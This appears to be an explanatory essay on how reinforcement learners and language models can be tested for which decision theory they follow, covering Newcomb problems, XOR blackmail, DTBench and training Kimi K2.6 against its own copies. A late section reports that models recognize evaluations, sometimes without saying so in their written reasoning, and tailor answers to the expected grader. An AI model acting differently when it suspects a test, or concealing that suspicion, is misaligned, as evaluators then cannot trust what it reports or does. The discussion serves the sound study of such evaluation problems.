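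With the usual prizes and a predictor that never errs, a backtracker gets $1,000,000 and a two-boxer gets $1,000. If the two types start out equally common and leave offspring in proportion to their winnings, only one player in 1,001 takes both boxes in the next generation. Albert and Heiner add a causal analysis to show that their result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. A player's type comes before the prediction and influences it, so inheriting the one-boxing type makes a player richer in the ordinary causal sense. If the predictors couldn't tell the types apart, both types would find the box full equally often, and the two-boxers would spread because taking both boxes always adds $1,000.

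Direct policy search does something similar with a single program. In the Newcomb problem that Bell and colleagues studied, the predictor reads the policy, so a policy that takes one box with probability x earns 5 + 5x on average. A search program might play 1,000 rounds with x = 0.5 and 1,000 with x = 0.6, compare the averages of about 7.5 and 8, and keep 0.6. It ends up always taking one box and earning 10 per round, while a Q-learner that converges in this problem earns 5.

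However, some algorithms adjust a policy directly without scoring it as a whole. REINFORCE, a standard "policy gradient" method, makes an action more likely when high rewards follow it. A small increase in x changes the policy's average payoff in two ways, and the rates of change are:

- through the learner's own actions: 10x − (5 + 10x) = −5
- through the predictor's response: x × 10 + (1 − x) × 10 = 10

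The total is 5, so raising x increases the expected reward. But REINFORCE estimates only the −5, because its derivation assumes that the policy affects rewards only through the actions, so it drifts toward two-boxing. The search program compares whole batches of rounds, so it measures both effects, provided that the predictor reads the policy being tested. If the predictor reads the learner's usual policy instead, the search program also measures −5 and learns to two-box.

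### Doing what has worked well

In his 2019 work on approval-directed agents, Oesterheld listed only three earlier works on which decision theory existing reinforcement learners follow: a set of experiments from 2016, his own short note *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (2018), and a work by Albert and Heiner, which he included with a "perhaps".

The note starts from the worry that decision theories can't be tested, because nobody can observe what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. A learner can still follow what psychologists call the law of effect. In a Newcomb-like problem, this means repeating the actions that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. Oesterheld argues that this amounts to EDT, and he calls the proof trivial. If the learner averages its past rewards for each action a, counting only cases in which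 it made the same observation o as now, then with enough cases each average approaches E[U | a, o]. EDT prescribes choosing the action with the highest such average.

The argument assumes that the learner has tried each action often enough and that the new problem resembles the old ones in how choices relate to payoffs. Results from rounds with a 99% accurate predictor, for example, don't show what to expect with a predictor that guesses. If a hidden factor influenced both the earlier choices and their payoffs, as in the casino, the average payoffs include its influence and mislead a learner that now chooses for some other reason. Finally, the argument leads to EDT only if the learner credits rewards to the action it took after a certain observation, rather than to its policy as a whole.

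*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the 2016 experiments, which involve two underwater robots and two leaking oil wells. Each robot can repair a leak or leave it. A robot's payoff is −2,000 if both repair, −4,000 if it repairs alone, −1,000 if only the other repairs, and −3,000 if neither does. These are the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma in the first section, multiplied by 1,000 and then lowered by 3,000, so the threshold for cooperation is again 0.75.

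In the Newcomb version, the other party's choice matched the robot's with a fixed probability. The experimenters ran two learners for 10,000 rounds, SARSA and one that averages all its past payoffs, and averaged the results over 50 runs. SARSA learned to leave the leak when the probability of a match was low and to repair it when it was high. Near 0.75 it chose more or less at random. The averaging learner switched more sharply from leaving the leak to repairing it. In the prisoner's dilemma version, the learners left the leaks when each received its own payoff and repaired them when each received the sum of both payoffs.

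The experimenters fixed the probability of a match, so each action's average reward had to approach the EDT value. The runs confirm that these learners find the action with the higher average reward, but none of the runs used a problem where EDT and an updateless theory lead to different choices.

### Repeated Newcomb and a learned causal model

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes the same behavior in causal terms. In a discussion under the forum post *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), she objected that decision theorists take an agent's model of the world as given and ask only how to choose with it, whereas a real agent has to learn its model. She argued that any reinforcement learner in a repeated Newcomb problem will end up taking one box because that gets it the money. The learner learns a model in which taking one box causes the money to be there.

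Finnveden replied that reinforcement learners without a model learn EDT's policy in most or all situations. Kosoy had compared them to CDT on the grounds that actions have no causes in a reinforcement learner's picture of the world, since the learner sets them freely. If the predictor is 99% accurate, EDT's P(full | one box) and the learned causal model's P(full | do(one box)) are both 0.99, so the learner's one-boxing fits both theories, as the Q-learner's did in the last section. Whether the learner follows CDT depends partly on whether CDT's causes must be physical, and its choices in this problem can't settle that.

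Kosoy's "any" is too strong, since a learner that scores single actions has no reason to take one box if the predictor knows only its policy. Later in the thread she called this variant more difficult, because an agent can hardly discover by observation that the prediction depends on its policy. She also expects a learner to take both boxes if the predictor only analyzes the learner's source code and ignores its choices.

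Abram Demski, another AI researcher, asked Kosoy about predictors that are much slower than the agent and learn from its past choices. He worried that the agent might never settle, because whether it was taking one box or both, it might favor the hypothesis that the other choice would earn more. Kosoy answered that a fast agent can model a slow predictor completely, so it will learn that taking one box for long enough causes the predictor to fill that box.

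Demski then supposed that the rounds are so far apart that the agent hardly cares about the next one. In a simple version, the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Taking one box costs $1,000 now and brings $1,000,000 next round, which is worth γ × $1,000,000 now. The agent therefore gains from taking one box if γ is above 0.001. Below that, it takes both boxes every time, although it would prefer to be known as a one-boxer. Kosoy considered this correct for an agent that cares so little about the future, and added that an agent needs to value the future to have time to learn anything. With the usual prizes, even γ = 0.01 gives a CDT agent an ordinary reason to take one box, so a tester would need a γ even closer to zero.

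Demski didn't think discounting was the real issue. An agent that knows it is facing its last Newcomb problem has no future rewards to protect, and even a slow predictor can work that out. If the agent knows in advance which round is last, backward reasoning removes the reason to take one box in the earlier rounds too. He also imagined a predictor that has the agent's source code and time to think before the first round. An agent disposed to take one box would then earn more even in the first round.

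Kosoy replied that the agent would have to learn that such predictors are accurate, perhaps by meeting many of them, and would then again conclude that one-boxing causes the money to be in the box. She added that an agent with far more computing power than the predictor could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Demski answered that the agent has no motive to do so, and could instead settle its choice early in its deliberation, while a slow predictor can still follow its reasoning.

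Kosoy found this reasonable and sketched a learner that could do it. The predictor sees the agent's state at the start of each round and simulates the agent, which works unless the agent runs programs that take too much compute to simulate. The agent can then learn that it does well when it avoids such programs and cooperates. This answers the objection about slow predictors when the agent has many rounds to learn in. It doesn't help an agent that faces such a problem only once, unless the agent can practice on similar problems beforehand, as Demski proposed.

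### Repeated XOR blackmail

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresees the actual choice, a learner that averages rewards by action and one that scores whole policies both learn to take one box, so the problem can't be used to tell them apart. They behave differently in a repeated version of XOR blackmail.

Suppose termites infest the house in 1% of rounds, at random. The costs and the predictor's rule are the same as in the one-shot problem, so a letter comes only if the learner would pay and there are no termites, or would refuse and there are. In 1,000 rounds in which the learner would pay, it gets about 990 letters and never has termites after one. The ten or so infestations come without a letter. In 1,000 rounds in which it would refuse, it gets about ten letters, and there are termites every time. The two learners therefore arrive at different values:

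| What the learner averages | Paying | Refusing | It learns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward after a letter, by action | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Pay |
| Reward over all rounds, by policy | −$10,990 | −$10,000 | Refuse |

The policy values are the ones FDT uses in the one-shot problem. The policy-scoring learner acts as FDT and updateless EDT recommend in that problem, and the action-averaging learner acts as EDT recommends. Both learners do what has worked well in the past, but the policy-scoring learner counts the many rounds in which its policy of refusing kept letters from arriving, while the action-averaging learner records nothing for rounds without a letter.

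This requires a predictor that tracks the learner's actual choice. If the predictor knew only the learner's probability of paying and made its own random draw, the choice after a letter would give no evidence about termites, and the action-averaging learner would also learn to refuse.

A tester also has to run the problem for long enough. Suppose a Q-learner starts with both values at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, and pays the first letter. The value of paying drops to −100, so refusing looks better. Unless it explores, it gets no more letters until there are termites, which takes about 100 rounds on average. When it refuses that letter, the value of refusing drops to −100,000, and the learner pays from then on. A tester who stopped after 50 rounds would probably conclude that it refuses.

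Noise makes it hard for the policy-scoring learner to tell the two policies apart, because their average payoffs differ by only $990 per round and a single infestation costs $1,000,000. The learner would need about 80,000 rounds with each policy before the expected difference was twice its standard error. If termites cost only $10,000, the difference would still be $990, but a few dozen rounds would usually reveal it. The action-averaging learner would still pay, since −$1,000 is better than −$10,000.

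### Learning with incomplete models

Kosoy expects learners that use incomplete models to refuse the blackmail too. Such models specify some features of the environment and leave the rest open. She proposes them because a Bayesian learner's usual guarantees require the true environment to be among its hypotheses. This is unrealistic if the environment contains a predictor that can simulate the learner and is therefore more complex than the learner. The theory built on incomplete models is called infra-Bayesianism.

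Given an incomplete model, the learner values each policy by the worst case among all environments that fit the model. This value is a guarantee. If a true model is among the learner's hypotheses and the learner is able to learn it, the learner should end up earning at least the best guarantee that the model offers. Kosoy compares two incomplete models of the blackmail:

1. Termites come in 1% of rounds, whatever the learner does.
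2. If the learner pays, there are no termites.

Under model 1, refusing guarantees an average of −$10,000 per round. Paying guarantees only −$11,000, because the model doesn't specify how often letters come, so one might come every round. Model 2 also fits everything the learner will observe, but it guarantees only −$1,000,000, because it allows termites in every round without a letter, when the learner has no chance to pay. Model 2 therefore doesn't affect what the learner does. A fuller version of it, which includes the fact that a payer gets letters in 99% of rounds, still guarantees only −$10,990, which is worse than the −$10,000 from refusing under model 1, so the learner refuses.

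Model 1 has to be a claim about all rounds taken together. Kosoy describes it as the stronger claim that termites are equally likely whether or not a letter has arrived, but a learner that refuses finds termites after every letter, which would refute that claim.

The learner must also still want to refuse once it has a letter in hand. Ordinary conditioning discards the rounds without a letter, which leaves −$1,000 for paying and −$1,000,000 for refusing. The update rule in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* keeps the value of the discarded branches and adds it as a constant, called the offset. If the learner knows how the blackmail works, the values after a letter are:

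- pay: 0.99 × (−1,000) + offset of −10,000 = −$10,990
- refuse: 0.01 × (−1,000,000) + offset of 0 = −$10,000

These are the same as before the letter, so the learner keeps to its plan. The rule then rescales the values. The ranking stays the same only if the learner uses the same scale for both policies, since rescaling each one separately would bring back −$1,000 and −$1,000,000.

### Counterfactual mugging

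Incomplete models don't help in counterfactual mugging. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a version in which an honest predictor tosses a coin. After tails, it asks the agent for $1. After heads, it gives the agent $10, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.50, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But when the agent hears the request, the coin has already landed tails, and paying only loses $1. EDT and CDT recommend refusing, while updateless theories recommend paying.

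Kosoy doesn't see how an agent could learn from observation that the predictor works this way. In any one round, the learner sees either its answer to the request or whether it gets the $10, never both. After heads, the learner has taken no action that round that could explain the reward. A learner that averages rewards by action finds that paying brings −$1 and refusing brings $0, so it refuses. Kosoy's learner with incomplete models fails for a related reason. None of its models lets a reward depend on what the learner would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

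The learner would solve this if it could bind itself before the toss to pay after tails. Committing is an action like any other, so the learner can compare rounds with and without it, and it will find that committing earns $4.50 more on average. Direct policy search achieves the same thing without a commitment action, because it holds one policy fixed for many rounds and credits all the rewards to that policy. But the learner's records would look the same if the predictor rewarded agents that had paid in the past, so even a learner that pays hasn't necessarily learned that the predictor responds to a hypothetical choice.

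Demski objected that an agent might commit itself to something stupid before it knows enough about the world, and be stuck with it forever. Kosoy agreed that commitments have to expire after a finite time. Demski thought this would usually work, though not when several agents race to commit first. Kosoy also doubts that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve counterfactual mugging, because she isn't convinced it is a fair problem. Her point about learning matters to testers because a learner's refusal to pay may mean only that it never had a way to find out about the $10.

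### Experiments with infra-Bayesian learners

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reports what its authors call the first working implementation of such a learner. Where the agent has probabilities, it averages over the possibilities as a Bayesian does. Where it has no basis for probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, it assumes the worst. When the researchers gave it no Knightian uncertainty, its choices exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent in four bandit problems, each with two slot machines.

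Their Newcomb experiment put $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. A predictor with accuracy α reads the agent's probability p of taking one box and predicts one-boxing with probability p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent scores a range of values of p by the formula

10 × (p × (2α − 1) + 1 − α) + (1 − p)

This rises with p when 10 × (2α − 1) is above 1, which means α must be above 0.55, the threshold from the previous section. The agent's choices over 1,000 episodes matched this threshold.

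The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and nothing to be pessimistic about. Any program that maximized the same formula over p would have made the same choices, so the result supports scoring whole policies but not the infra-Bayesian treatment of uncertainty. The researchers write that EDT also takes one box here but for a different reason, and that their agent's reason is the correct one. The experiment can't show this, because either reason would lead to the same choices.

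Learning comes in with the "trap bandit". One machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying machine occasionally also costs the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has no probability for being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents start with one, which may be badly wrong. Regret is the expected reward that an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true world. The medians for the infra-Bayesian agent and for a Bayesian agent that always picks the machine with the highest expected reward were:

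| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Pessimism protected the agent from a wrong prior, but a Bayesian agent with the right prior did just as well. In mostly safe worlds, the pessimistic agent did far worse because it kept avoiding the better machine. In risky worlds, a Bayesian agent that used Thompson sampling with the wrong prior had a catastrophe rate of 64.5%, about as bad as the one in the table.

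These machines respond only to the agent's actions, so CDT, EDT and FDT agree about them, and the differences in the table come from how the agents handle uncertainty. A pessimistic learner can depart from all three theories. In another experiment, one machine paid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second machine, because its worst case is better, and would have done so however often the first one paid. A tester who assumed that the agent maximized expected reward would have to conclude that its beliefs hardly responded to evidence.

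The implementation works only for small sets of hypotheses and for problems without states, in which the agent sees nothing before it acts. The agent therefore can't yet receive a blackmail letter or a request for $1, so the experiments don't test Kosoy's prediction that such a learner would refuse the blackmail.

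## Testing language models

The behavior of the learners in the last two sections follows from their update rules. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, mostly don't allow such derivations. But they can do something a Q-learner can't, which is to read a description of Newcomb's problem, reason about it in writing and state an opinion. A tester can therefore ask a language model for three different things:

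1. A choice: the model plays the game itself, and its answer determines its payoff.
2. A verdict: the tester describes a case and asks what someone in it should do.
3. An opinion: the tester asks which decision theory is correct.

What a model says about decision theory can differ from how it acts. A model might call CDT mistaken and still defect against its copy, or cooperate without having any view about the theories. Quine's requirement that a speaker be able to state the rule that guides him doesn't identify which theory a language model follows, because the model can state all three.

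A language model usually receives no payoff for its verdicts and opinions. People or other programs may have graded its answers during training, so its verdicts may reflect the graders' decision theory, as in Oesterheld's results about overseers.

### The 2024 question set

Oesterheld and his co-authors published the main set of test questions, now called DTBench, in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024). According to the research organization Epoch AI, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them original and written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test capabilities, such as working out what CDT would recommend in a certain scenario, and have correct answers. The other 130 are about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing, and have no objectively correct answer.

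A second decision theorist, Emery Cooper, independently checked every capability question (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Random guessing scores 40% on these questions, and the developers believe a perfect reasoner would score 100% or very close to it.

Scoring attitude questions separately from capability questions helps a tester tell whether a model's answers reflect its views or a failure to understand the scenarios. On attitude questions with two options, a model that doesn't understand the scenarios might agree with EDT half the time, and so might a model that understands them and finds both theories equally convincing. Only the second model would do well on the capability questions.

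The attitude scores record whether an answer agrees with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither, with no label for FDT. In a comment under *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, one of the developers said this was partly a decision about scope. The developers would like to add updatelessness as another dimension, but they consider FDT less well defined than EDT and CDT. The developer who commented also didn't know of any case in which FDT and updateless EDT unambiguously differ.

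An answer can match a decision theory for reasons unrelated to that theory. The developer's hypothetical example was a question about whether to vote, where voting might count as the EDT answer. Other commenters objected that someone who cares about other people can have a good causal reason to vote in a close election, and that many people like voting. An EDT agent that has seen the polls might also stay home, because its own vote is then weak evidence of how others will vote.

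According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the main finding from 2024 was that models that answered more capability questions correctly tended to have attitudes more favorable to EDT. The models from 2024 are now well behind the best ones, so their individual scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Results from 2026

Anthropic ran the same questions on its recent Claude models and found the same correlation. It also varied how much computation each model could use for each answer. With more computation, the models' answers showed a better understanding of decision theory and agreed with EDT more often. Differences in training data between models can't fully explain the correlation, because it also appears when the same model thinks for longer. But longer thinking also gives a model more time to recognize a famous puzzle or guess what answer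 the tester wants.

The written reasoning suggests that "agreement with EDT" is a misleading description. At the highest effort setting, Mythos 5 mentioned FDT in most of its answers to the attitude questions. Anthropic examined 102 answers in which the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend:

| What Mythos 5 concluded | Answers | What it chose |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agrees with EDT | 90 | The FDT and EDT answer every time |
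| FDT agrees with CDT, against EDT | 12 | The FDT answer 10 times |

A scoring system without an FDT label would count at least 90 of these 102 answers as agreeing with EDT, although the answers in the 12 cases where EDT and FDT disagree suggest FDT. One of those 12 cases is a version of XOR blackmail in which paying costs $100 million and the scandal costs $150 million. Mythos 5 noted that EDT recommends paying, but refused to pay.

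If the model's answers are sincere, this pattern fits "updateless EDT or FDT" better than it fits EDT or CDT. But the model judged what FDT recommends, and Anthropic had no expert labels to check those judgments against. The sample also includes only answers in which the model discussed FDT, so it doesn't show what the model does when it doesn't think of FDT.

Later reports give less information about attitudes. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 lists no decision theory evaluation in its contents. The August index by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues includes the capability questions but not the attitude questions. Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly. When a model scores that high, its attitudes are unlikely to come from misunderstanding the theories.

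When asked for their favorite decision theory in a question that didn't name any, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in 100 out of 100 samples. One commenter under the Kimi post thought such answers show only that a model can guess what its user wants to hear, since people who bring up FDT are usually fans of it. If the models were guessing here, though, they could only have guessed from being asked about decision theory.

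### Training Kimi K2.6 against itself

The Q-learning and REINFORCE results suggest that reinforcement learning against copies should teach a model to defect. In August 2026, researchers tested whether such training would also change how a model evaluates CDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports the experiment, which used Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI.

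The researchers wrote 32 prompts. In each one, Kimi plays a prisoner's dilemma once against another instance with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the same prompt. In one prompt, the two instances run market stalls and either keep the standard price or slash it. In another, each writes a haiku, and the payoffs depend only on whether the haiku mentions a river. The prompts do not contain words like "prisoner", "defect", "twin" and "Newcomb", but Kimi reliably recognized the game anyway. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 2 in half of the prompts, as in the twin dilemma from the first section, and 10 in the other half.

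At each training step, Kimi wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each answer consisted of reasoning followed by a choice. An answer's grade was the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15 answers. Training then made answers graded above the group's average more likely and those graded below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average.

Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate and 8 defect, and the payoffs are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average grade is 0.5.

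| Choice | Points against the other 15 | Grade | Grade minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 7 × 1 + 8 × (−1) = −1 | −0.07 | −0.57 |
| Defect | 8 × 2 + 7 × 0 = 16 | 1.07 | +0.57 |

Training therefore reinforces the 8 defecting answers and weakens the 8 cooperating ones. With these payoffs, a defector gets 17 more points in total than a cooperator, whatever the mix. If all 16 answers cooperate, each gets a grade of 1, which is also the average, so training changes nothing. The same happens if all 16 defect and each gets 0. The group would be better off if everyone cooperated, but comparing answers within the group doesn't reward this.

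Training favors defection because all 16 answers come from the same policy and face the same mix of opponents, so comparing them measures the effect of changing one choice while the copies' behavior stays the same. REINFORCE drifts toward two-boxing in the policy-reading Newcomb problem for the same reason. The researchers point out that reinforcing answers by their raw grades would also favor defection on average, but with more noise, so subtracting the average isn't the cause. If they had instead rewarded each answer with the two players' total points, training would have favored cooperation in the prompts with a temptation of 2. With a temptation of 10, a defector and a cooperator together get 9 points, while two cooperators get 2 and two defectors get 0, so training would have favored a mixture of the two choices.

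Training converged after 70 steps. The researchers then compared Kimi's attitudes before and after:

- They asked Kimi for its favorite decision theory in 1,000 samples. It named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. Most of its other preferences were for FDT or UDT, not for EDT.
- On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT-only to CDT-only, and 2 moved the other way. One more answer moved from neither to CDT-only. On balance, about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT now agreed only with CDT.
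- Kimi's understanding of the theories hardly changed. It still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly.

Most of the 24 answers were about situations unlike the training games. Only 3 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were about stag hunts (games in which cooperating is best if the other player also cooperates) and 3 were about abstract questions. The two answers that moved toward EDT were also about abstract questions, so the net shift on the benchmark's abstract questions was only one answer. The evidence that Kimi's general opinion changed therefore comes mainly from the open question.

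The researchers stress that they showed only that the effect is possible. They chose a setup that made it easy to observe, and they think companies are very unlikely to train their models on games that mirror the twin dilemma so directly. In more general training with several agents, the pressure toward CDT may be weaker and noisier, although there may be far more of it. The researchers have no good estimate of its size, and they think other training might easily override it.

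This caution helps explain why more capable models have been moving away from CDT, even if reinforcement learning against copies favors it. One of DTBench's developers suggested in the comments that AI companies may not yet be doing much of this kind of training. The benchmark was created partly to detect it if they did.

### Did Kimi adopt causal decision theory?

Training reinforces whole answers, including the reasoning. In a sample from the first training step on the market stall prompt, Kimi first writes that slashing the price is better whatever the other stall does. It then writes that an identical copy will make the same choice, and it holds the price. In a sample from step 70, it still mentions the copy, but it gives CDT's argument that its choice can't influence a simultaneous one, and it slashes the price. But training would have reinforced this argument whether it produced the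 choice or merely came before it, so the result has at least four explanations.

The simplest explanation is that Kimi adopted CDT. This would explain why its answers changed in problems about predictors, where it had no training. It fits less well with Kimi's answers to the abstract questions in the benchmark, which should have been among the first to change.

Alternatively, Kimi may have learned that defecting gets better results in games like these, and extended this to similar situations. The 3 stag hunt answers would fit such a habit. CDT recommends the uncooperative option in a stag hunt only if the agent thinks the other player is too unlikely to cooperate, whereas a habit of defecting doesn't depend on that belief. A habit explains the answers to the open question about the correct theory less well, because that question doesn't describe a game.

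Kimi may also have learned to say what usually accompanies defection. Texts about the prisoner's dilemma often link defecting with CDT, and training may have strengthened both together. The researchers found a similar association in Kimi's remarks about LessWrong, an internet forum where FDT is popular. In an early run, the trained model chose CDT on a question about a LessWrong survey and called the forum's users amateurs. This hostility was not new, since untrained Kimi also tended to disparage the forum in the samples where it chose CDT. Training raised the share of CDT answers to this question from 11.8% to 25.4%, so the disparaging remarks became more common too.

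Finally, Kimi may have been right that a non-causal theory also recommends defecting here. One commenter who generally prefers theories like FDT thought such theories should probably recommend defection in this setting.

One is that the copies share a policy but make separate random choices. The researchers find that EDT's recommendation then depends on what Kimi knows about its own policy. If Kimi knows that it either always cooperates or always defects, its copy must make the same choice, so EDT recommends cooperating. If Kimi already knows its exact probability of cooperating, EDT recommends defecting, as it does for other agents that know their own policy. If Kimi instead considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, its choice matches its copy's with probability 2/3. This is below the threshold of 0.75, so EDT recommends defecting even with the smaller temptation of 2.

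The larger temptation of 10 also changes what is best for the group. If all copies cooperate with probability c and choose independently, each gets on average

c² × 1 + c × (1 − c) × (10 − 1) = 9c − 8c²

This is highest at c = 9/16, where it is about 2.5, compared with 1 if everyone always cooperates. So in half of the training prompts, the best shared policy is to defect 7 times out of 16. With a temptation of 2, the same formula reduces to c, so always cooperating is best.

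A further reason is that the grading uses differences from the group average, which always add up to zero, so cooperating together gains nothing by that measure. Another commenter concluded that Kimi was playing a zero-sum game. An FDT agent that cared only about these differences would be indifferent between everyone cooperating and everyone defecting, and even slight doubt that the other answers followed the same rule would lead it to defect.

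However, the prompts didn't tell Kimi how it was graded, and none of these arguments appears in the published sample from step 70. Even if Kimi correctly judged that FDT recommends defecting, that wouldn't make CDT a better theory. The commenter thought Kimi moved toward CDT anyway because CDT gives a more straightforward argument for defecting. This explanation relies partly on the idea that Kimi picked up whatever usually accompanies defection.

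### Tests that would separate the explanations

Two new versions of the game would help distinguish CDT from EDT and FDT. In both, Kimi knows the payoffs and is scored on its own points, not against a group average. In the copying version, the other instance sees Kimi's move and automatically makes the same one. In the identical version, both instances move at once, but they run on the same input with the same random numbers, so their moves are certain to match. In either version, Kimi gets 1 point if it cooperates and 0 if it defects. EDT and FDT recommend cooperating in both versions, but CDT recommends it only in the copying version, because that is the only one where Kimi's move causes the other instance's move.

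For a third test, the researchers could do a new training run that teaches Kimi to defect against a program whose choice is unrelated to Kimi's. All three theories recommend defecting in that game, so learning to defect there would not favor CDT over the other two. The prompts would have to be ones where Kimi sometimes cooperates before this training, perhaps out of politeness, because otherwise there would be no cooperation to train away.

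The explanations predict different results:

| What Kimi learned | Copying version | Identical version | Support for CDT after training against an unrelated program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Cooperate | Defect | About the same as before |
| Defection pays in such games | Defect | Defect | About the same as before |
| To say what accompanies defection | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Rises as it did in the experiment |
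| A non-causal theory also defects in training | Cooperate | Cooperate | About the same as before |

The researchers gave the location of the trained model's checkpoint, so the first two tests don't need retraining. One would also have to run them on Kimi before training, since the comparison would be useless if the model already defected in the copying version. The results may be mixed, because Kimi could have learned a bit of each.

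Another test could check whether Kimi's support for CDT rose because it learned to say what accompanies defection. The researchers could repeat the original training but have Kimi answer without written reasoning, so that training never reinforces an argument for CDT. If support for CDT rose just as much, the written arguments couldn't be the cause. Support might still rise because Kimi associates defecting with CDT from text it was trained on earlier, so this test is weaker than training against an unrelated program.

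A commenter proposed explaining the grading rule in the prompts, which would test the hypothesis that Kimi judged the game correctly. If Kimi follows a non-causal theory, it should defect when told that only the difference from the group's average counts, and cooperate in the identical version when told that its own points count. If it follows CDT, the explanation shouldn't affect its choice.

### Familiar problems and sensitive wording

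Published discussions of Newcomb's problem go back to 1969, so a language model's training data probably includes many answers to it. A model that takes one box may be repeating the answer that appeared most often in that data. Newly written questions, like those in DTBench, make this less likely but don't rule it out, because a model can recognize a familiar problem in a new story. Kimi recognized the prisoner's dilemma in prompts about stalls and satellites, and its reasoning mentioned "superrationality", the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's term for cooperating with someone who reasons exactly as you do.

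A tester can use this familiarity by changing the problem until the well-known answer is wrong. Suppose the transparent box holds $1,000, the opaque box holds $1,500 or nothing, and the predictor is right 70% of the time. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.7 × $1,500 = $1,050, and taking both is worth 0.3 × $1,500 + $1,000 = $1,450. FDT gives the same values if the predictor models the agent's decision rule, and CDT always recommends both boxes, so all three theories recommend taking both. A model that still takes one box is probably reciting. For a model that recites "take both boxes", the tester can restore the usual prizes and have a machine fill the opaque box after the choice, so that all three theories recommend one box.

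Wording can matter even more than training. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterward. When they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the twin prisoner's dilemma, it answered yes in none of 20 samples before or after training. LessWrong users typically favor cooperating in this dilemma, so the two questions should get the same answer. While reasoning about the second question, the trained model came to agree with the forum that cooperating is rational.

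A tester who asked only the first question would have concluded that Kimi now follows CDT, but Kimi's answers to the second question had not changed. One commenter argued that a language model contains many characters with different views, and that it makes little sense to ask which theory the whole model prefers. This may go too far, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer every time. But they were answering one question with one wording, and the Kimi results show how much the wording can matter. Testers should therefore ask each question in several ways, at several effort settings, and report how much the answers vary.

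### Models that recognize a test

A model may also detect that a prompt is a test. At the first training step, Kimi wrote that many puzzles of this kind are designed to get a model to cooperate with its copy. At step 35, it wrote that the prompt might be testing which kind of reasoning it would use. Before training, it wrote that the question about the LessWrong survey might come from a benchmark, and it tried to work out the expected answer.

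Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 often recognizes evaluations and reasons about how it will be graded, but doesn't always write this down. Anthropic also says this awareness might partly explain the model's refusal to pay in XOR blackmail. The model may therefore have recognized the test even if its written reasoning doesn't mention it.

A model that thinks it is taking a test may not believe in the $1,000,000. It may care instead about getting a good grade, in which case it will give the answer it expects the grader to prefer, whichever decision theory it follows. It may also expect the tester to run the same question on many copies of it, and this kind of belief about simulation can lead even a CDT agent to take one box.

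A tester could make the choice part of a longer task, in which a model works alongside copies of itself and the result affects its score. One commenter hoped for a benchmark of this kind, which would measure how models behave in decision environments instead of what they say about theories. The twin dilemma is easier to embed in ordinary work than Newcomb's problem, because programs often share a quota or a budget. The tester could tell the model in half of the runs that it is being tested. If this changes the model's choices, testers can't assume that its answers to DTBench show what it does elsewhere. If it changes nothing, the model may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognized the test in both halves.

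Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 also describes inhibiting the model's internal representations of being evaluated. Doing this while asking the XOR blackmail question would more directly check whether the model refuses to pay because it suspects a test. If it still refused, that explanation would be less likely. If it started paying, the tester would have to find out whether the intervention had removed only the suspicion or had also damaged the reasoning behind the refusal.

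## What a finite set of tests can establish

Suppose a tester has ruled out the possibility that the learner has odd beliefs, has unusual goals or suspects a test. The number of tests needed then depends on how often the learner makes mistakes, and even more on which rival theories the tester is willing to consider.

### A closed list of candidates

Suppose the tester knows that the learner follows one of N theories and never makes a mistake, and that for every pair of these theories the tester has a test on which the two disagree. Then N − 1 tests are enough to identify the theory, and the tester can pick them in advance. The tester starts with all N theories in one group. As long as some group contains two theories, the tester adds a test on which those two disagree and splits the groups according to what each theory predicts on it. Each added test splits at least one group, and N theories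 can't form more than N groups, so every theory is in its own group after at most N − 1 tests.

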